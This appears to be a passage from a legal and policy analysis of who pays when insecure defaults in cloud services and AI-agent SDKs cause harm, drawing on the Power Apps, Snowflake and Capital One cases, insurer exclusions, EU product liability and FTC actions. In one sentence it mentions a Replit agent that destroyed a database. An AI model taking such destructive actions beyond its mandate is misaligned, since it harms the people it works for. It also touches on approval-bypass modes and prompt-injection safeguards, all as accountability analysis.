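Microsoft documented this correctly and included a warning. But several government bodies told UpGuard that their security reviews had missed the problem, and some of Microsoft's own teams missed it too. UpGuard reported it to Microsoft on June 24. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, having decided the behavior was "by design".

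UpGuard then spent weeks emailing and calling the organizations. Microsoft eventually warned its government customers, released a tool for checking portals, and turned the permissions on by default for new ones. Jercich reports in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* that Microsoft maintained that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way and that its main design tool already had strong privacy settings.

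There is no public record of anyone making a large payment. The organizations had to close the leaks and deal with the people affected, about 750,000 in Indiana alone. Indiana also had to get the access logs from Microsoft before it could confirm that nobody except UpGuard had taken the data. After an incident, a builder on a hosted agent platform could likewise need evidence that the vendor holds.

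### Snowflake customers without a second factor

Snowflake stores and analyzes data for other companies. Starting in April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and took data from at least 165 organizations. The thefts allegedly affected more than 500 million people, according to *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana).

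Mandiant, the security company that investigated, traced every incident it handled to stolen customer passwords, some of them years old, according to SecurityWeek. It found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that the first of three causes Mandiant listed was that the accounts didn't have multi-factor authentication turned on. Snowflake offered this protection but had no built-in policy requiring users to enroll.

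Snowflake said its clients were responsible for turning on multi-factor authentication, according to teiss' *Judicial panel transfers Snowflake data breach cases to District of Montana*. The plaintiffs argue that Snowflake and its clients shared responsibility for protecting the data.

So far, the known payments have come from Snowflake's clients. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). AT&T's settlement was much larger, but it also covers an earlier breach unrelated to Snowflake, according to ConsumerAffairs' *$177 million AT&T class action settlement may affect you*.

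Snowflake may still have to pay over a data breach, because in October 2025 a judge let consumers continue their case against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Parents and students in Los Angeles, whose school district was a Snowflake customer, can also pursue negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). The rulings only allow the claims to proceed, and the litigation was still running in November 2026.

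Snowflake made multi-factor authentication the default for people using accounts created from October 2024, citing CISA's pledge. It first planned to block password-only logins everywhere by November 2025. After customers complained that the milestones were too complex, Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gave a later schedule that ends in October 2026.

### What the three cases have in common

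| Case | Vendor's default at the time | What the customer did | Who has paid, on public record | Vendor's later default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Metadata service answered any request from the server | Left a way for an outsider to make requests through its server | Capital One: $80 million fine, $190 million settlement | Safer version for new server types, scheduled for 2024 |
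| Power Apps, 2021 | List permissions off | Turned on a data feed and left permissions off | No large payment; organizations bore the cost of responding | Permissions on for new portals |
| Snowflake, 2024 | No required second factor | Left it optional | Clients, in several settlements | Second factor required for new accounts, then for existing ones |

These customers bore the cost even though none of them had loosened a restrictive default. They had either kept a permissive one or added a feature that made it dangerous. A builder who deliberately turns off an agent's approval prompts would presumably find it even harder to make the vendor pay.

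American courts have been somewhat more willing to consider claims against vendors whose own software was allegedly flawed. Accellion sold a file-transfer product that hackers exploited. *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (Inside Class Actions, 2024) reports that a judge found it plausible that the company owed a duty of care to its customers' customers, with whom it had no contract. *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (Grande, 2025) describes a similar case in which negligence claims can proceed against both the vendor of a file-transfer tool and companies that used it. If courts come to treat an unsafe default as a flaw in the product, these cases will matter for agents.

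### What agent vendors' guides and contracts say

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that the person or organization that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". If a company runs the agent on its own systems, it manages the credentials and access controls. If OpenAI or another provider runs the platform, the provider takes on more of the responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. In both arrangements, the builder is responsible for permissions, because it decides what the agent can reach and when the agent needs approval. The guide doesn't discuss who should pay if a builder never looked at a setting that the vendor chose.

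Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards against prompt injection "are not a guarantee". Anthropic therefore urges customers to think carefully about an agent's tools, data, permissions and environment. It also says security depends on choices made by everyone involved, which is true but doesn't settle who bears the consequences of a bad one. Google Cloud calls its relationship with customers "shared fate" and offers them secure templates, but customers remain responsible for their own data and access settings.

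The contracts give builders some protection, mostly against intellectual property claims. All three companies have promised to indemnify business customers, meaning to cover their legal costs and damages, if someone claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. That doesn't cover a mistaken refund or a deleted database like the one Replit's agent destroyed. OpenAI's 2023 promise also excluded customers who had disabled or ignored the company's relevant safety features, so a builder who changes a setting could lose even this protection. OpenAI's business terms have also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims about the applications they build.

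Standard terms also limit what a builder can recover. OpenAI and Anthropic have capped their liability at roughly what the customer paid them over the previous 12 months. A shop that spends $100 a month on its agent could recover at most about $1,200 of the $60,000 it would pay in the illustration.

These contracts don't bind the shop's customers, who never signed them. A customer can sue the shop, and can try to sue the vendor. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law divides the cost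 between vendor and builder.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers have begun to make it less certain that a builder's business insurance will cover an agent's mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and some other harms to outsiders. W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It removes coverage for almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

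These exclusions are optional, so two shops using the same agent could have very different cover. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard before insuring them.

In the model, ordinary insurance lowers s. If the insurer pays the shop's whole share and charges the same premium whatever the agent's settings are, the shop has no financial reason to keep approval prompts on. An exclusion raises s again, but it can leave customers worse off, because a small shop without insurance may be unable to pay them. A policy that charged less for restrictive permissions would avoid both problems, but the insurer would need to check that the shop didn't change the permissions later.

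### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which each member country implements through its own law, applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, whether downloaded or used over the internet, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

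The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that wasn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that wasn't used for work at all. Someone might have a claim if an agent permanently deleted her family photographs. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves, so a customer whose refund went to a fraudster would have no claim under it. Most of the harm in the refund illustration would therefore be left to other laws.

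Where the directive does apply, it limits several of the usual ways companies pass on the cost. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. It also can't reduce her compensation on the grounds that a hacker exploited the defect. If more than one company is liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

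A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules define the threshold, changing a setting is a substantial modification only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

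Turning on bypass mode in the Claude Agent SDK increases the risk, but Anthropic built that mode, named it and documented its dangers, so it would have trouble arguing that it didn't foresee anyone using it. The better reading is that choosing an offered setting usually isn't a substantial modification, while rewriting the SDK to remove a fixed limit could be. No court has ruled on this. The answer could change in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's own definition of substantial modification starts to apply, because that definition covers changes that affect the product's compliance with security requirements.

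The question may not matter much for the refund agent. The shop made a new product by combining an SDK with its own tools and instructions, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The shop could be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the vendor as the manufacturer of a defective component. The modification rule matters more for a contractor who resells a finished agent after loosening its permissions.

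### The FTC and insecure defaults

American regulators have taken action against companies over default settings. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

In 2016 the router manufacturer ASUS settled FTC charges that were partly about its default settings. Its routers let owners share files from a USB drive over the internet. The FTC alleged that the default settings opened the drive to anyone online without explaining this, and that every router came with "admin" as both user name and password. In 2014, hackers got into more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS agreed to run a security program and submit to outside audits for 20 years, but it paid no fine. In 2011 the FTC had acted against FrostWire, whose file-sharing app published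 people's existing photos and documents by default.

The FTC has found it harder to win when it can't identify victims. In 2017 it sued another router company, D-Link, over problems that included login details built into its camera software. A judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been misused, but allowed the agency to amend it. D-Link settled other claims in 2019.

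Unlike router buyers, the buyers of an agent SDK are developers, who can change the settings and may understand them. The customer with the broken kettle can't avoid the harm, which strengthens a case under the FTC's unfairness test. But the FTC could bring that case against the shop instead of the vendor, or against both.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer-protection violations, reportedly including documents on their safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands could cover default permissions, but the FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of shipping an unsafe default.

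### Making the vendor pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When thousands of builders share a default, that is often the vendor. Microsoft fixed the Power Apps default for all new portals with one change, while UpGuard needed weeks to reach 47 organizations one by one.

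Vendors also know more than any one shop about how their software is used. Anthropic can see that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, while a shop with one agent has no comparable data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 shops each face the $10,000 of expected yearly harm in the illustration. If the vendor spent $1 million on a design that halved the risk, it would prevent $50 million of harm a year. No single shop would pay for that work, and the vendor has little financial reason to do it if it bears none of the loss.

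But a vendor that paid for everything would have to set prices that cover its most careless customers. It might charge careful ones more, or remove options they need. The developers of a free library might have no money to pay. And if s fell to zero, the shop would loosen the setting for any saving, however small.

### Making the builder pay

The builder knows what the agent is for. OpenAI can't tell whether a function called `refund` pays out $5 or $50,000, or whether the shop can get a mistaken payment back. The shop also chooses the setting and keeps the $6,000.

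This argument applies well to a developer who reads a clear explanation and then turns approvals off, but it is much weaker for one who never saw the setting. The government bodies that used Power Apps had looked for security problems and still missed this one, so it is hard to call their exposure a choice. The builder's knowledge of their own context also doesn't help with risks that only the vendor can inspect, such as how often its classifier misses an attack.

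### Sharing the cost

Splitting the bill can leave both sides too careless, even though it sounds fair. If the shop and the vendor each paid half in the illustration, the shop's expected cost would be $5,000, still less than the $6,000 it saves by turning the prompts off, so it would turn them off.

Courts can avoid this by asking who failed to take reasonable care. If the shop had to pay for all the harm whenever it removed approvals without a sensible replacement, s would be 1 and the shop would keep the approvals, provided it had enough money or insurance to pay. The vendor could face the same test for what it controls, such as the default, the sample code and the clarity of the settings. If nobody changed the default, I think the vendor has the weaker excuse, because it is the only party that certainly made a decision.

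That approach needs evidence of who changed what. OpenAI recommends that companies keep records of who authorized an agent's work, what the agent did and what changed. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked frameworks for managing and auditing agents' permissions third in importance among all AI security priorities. A log that also recorded each setting's value, and whether a person had ever chosen it, would make these disputes much easier to resolve.

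### Does a warning in the setting's name shift the cost?

A builder who types `allow_dangerous_code=True` can't easily claim to be surprised when LangChain runs dangerous code, so it is reasonable for the builder to bear more of the cost than LangChain. The parameter's name is a better warning than one in the documentation because nobody can turn the setting on without seeing it.

But a shop can't tell from the word "dangerous" whether it is risking a crashed program or the exposure of every customer's address. A vendor that uses the word has also shown that it knew about the risk, which could count against it if a safer design was available at little cost. Under American product law, manufacturers are generally expected to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning that leaves a serious risk in place. The preamble to the EU directive similarly says that a warning can't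 by itself make a defective product safe. It also says that manufacturers should expect some misuse, such as mistakes by people who aren't concentrating, which would seem to include a clerk responding to her 300th prompt.

The warning is also seen only by the person who changes the setting, and in Langflow's case that was its developers, not its users. It might be fair for Langflow to pay more and LangChain less because of the word "dangerous", but that doesn't justify reducing the victim's total compensation.
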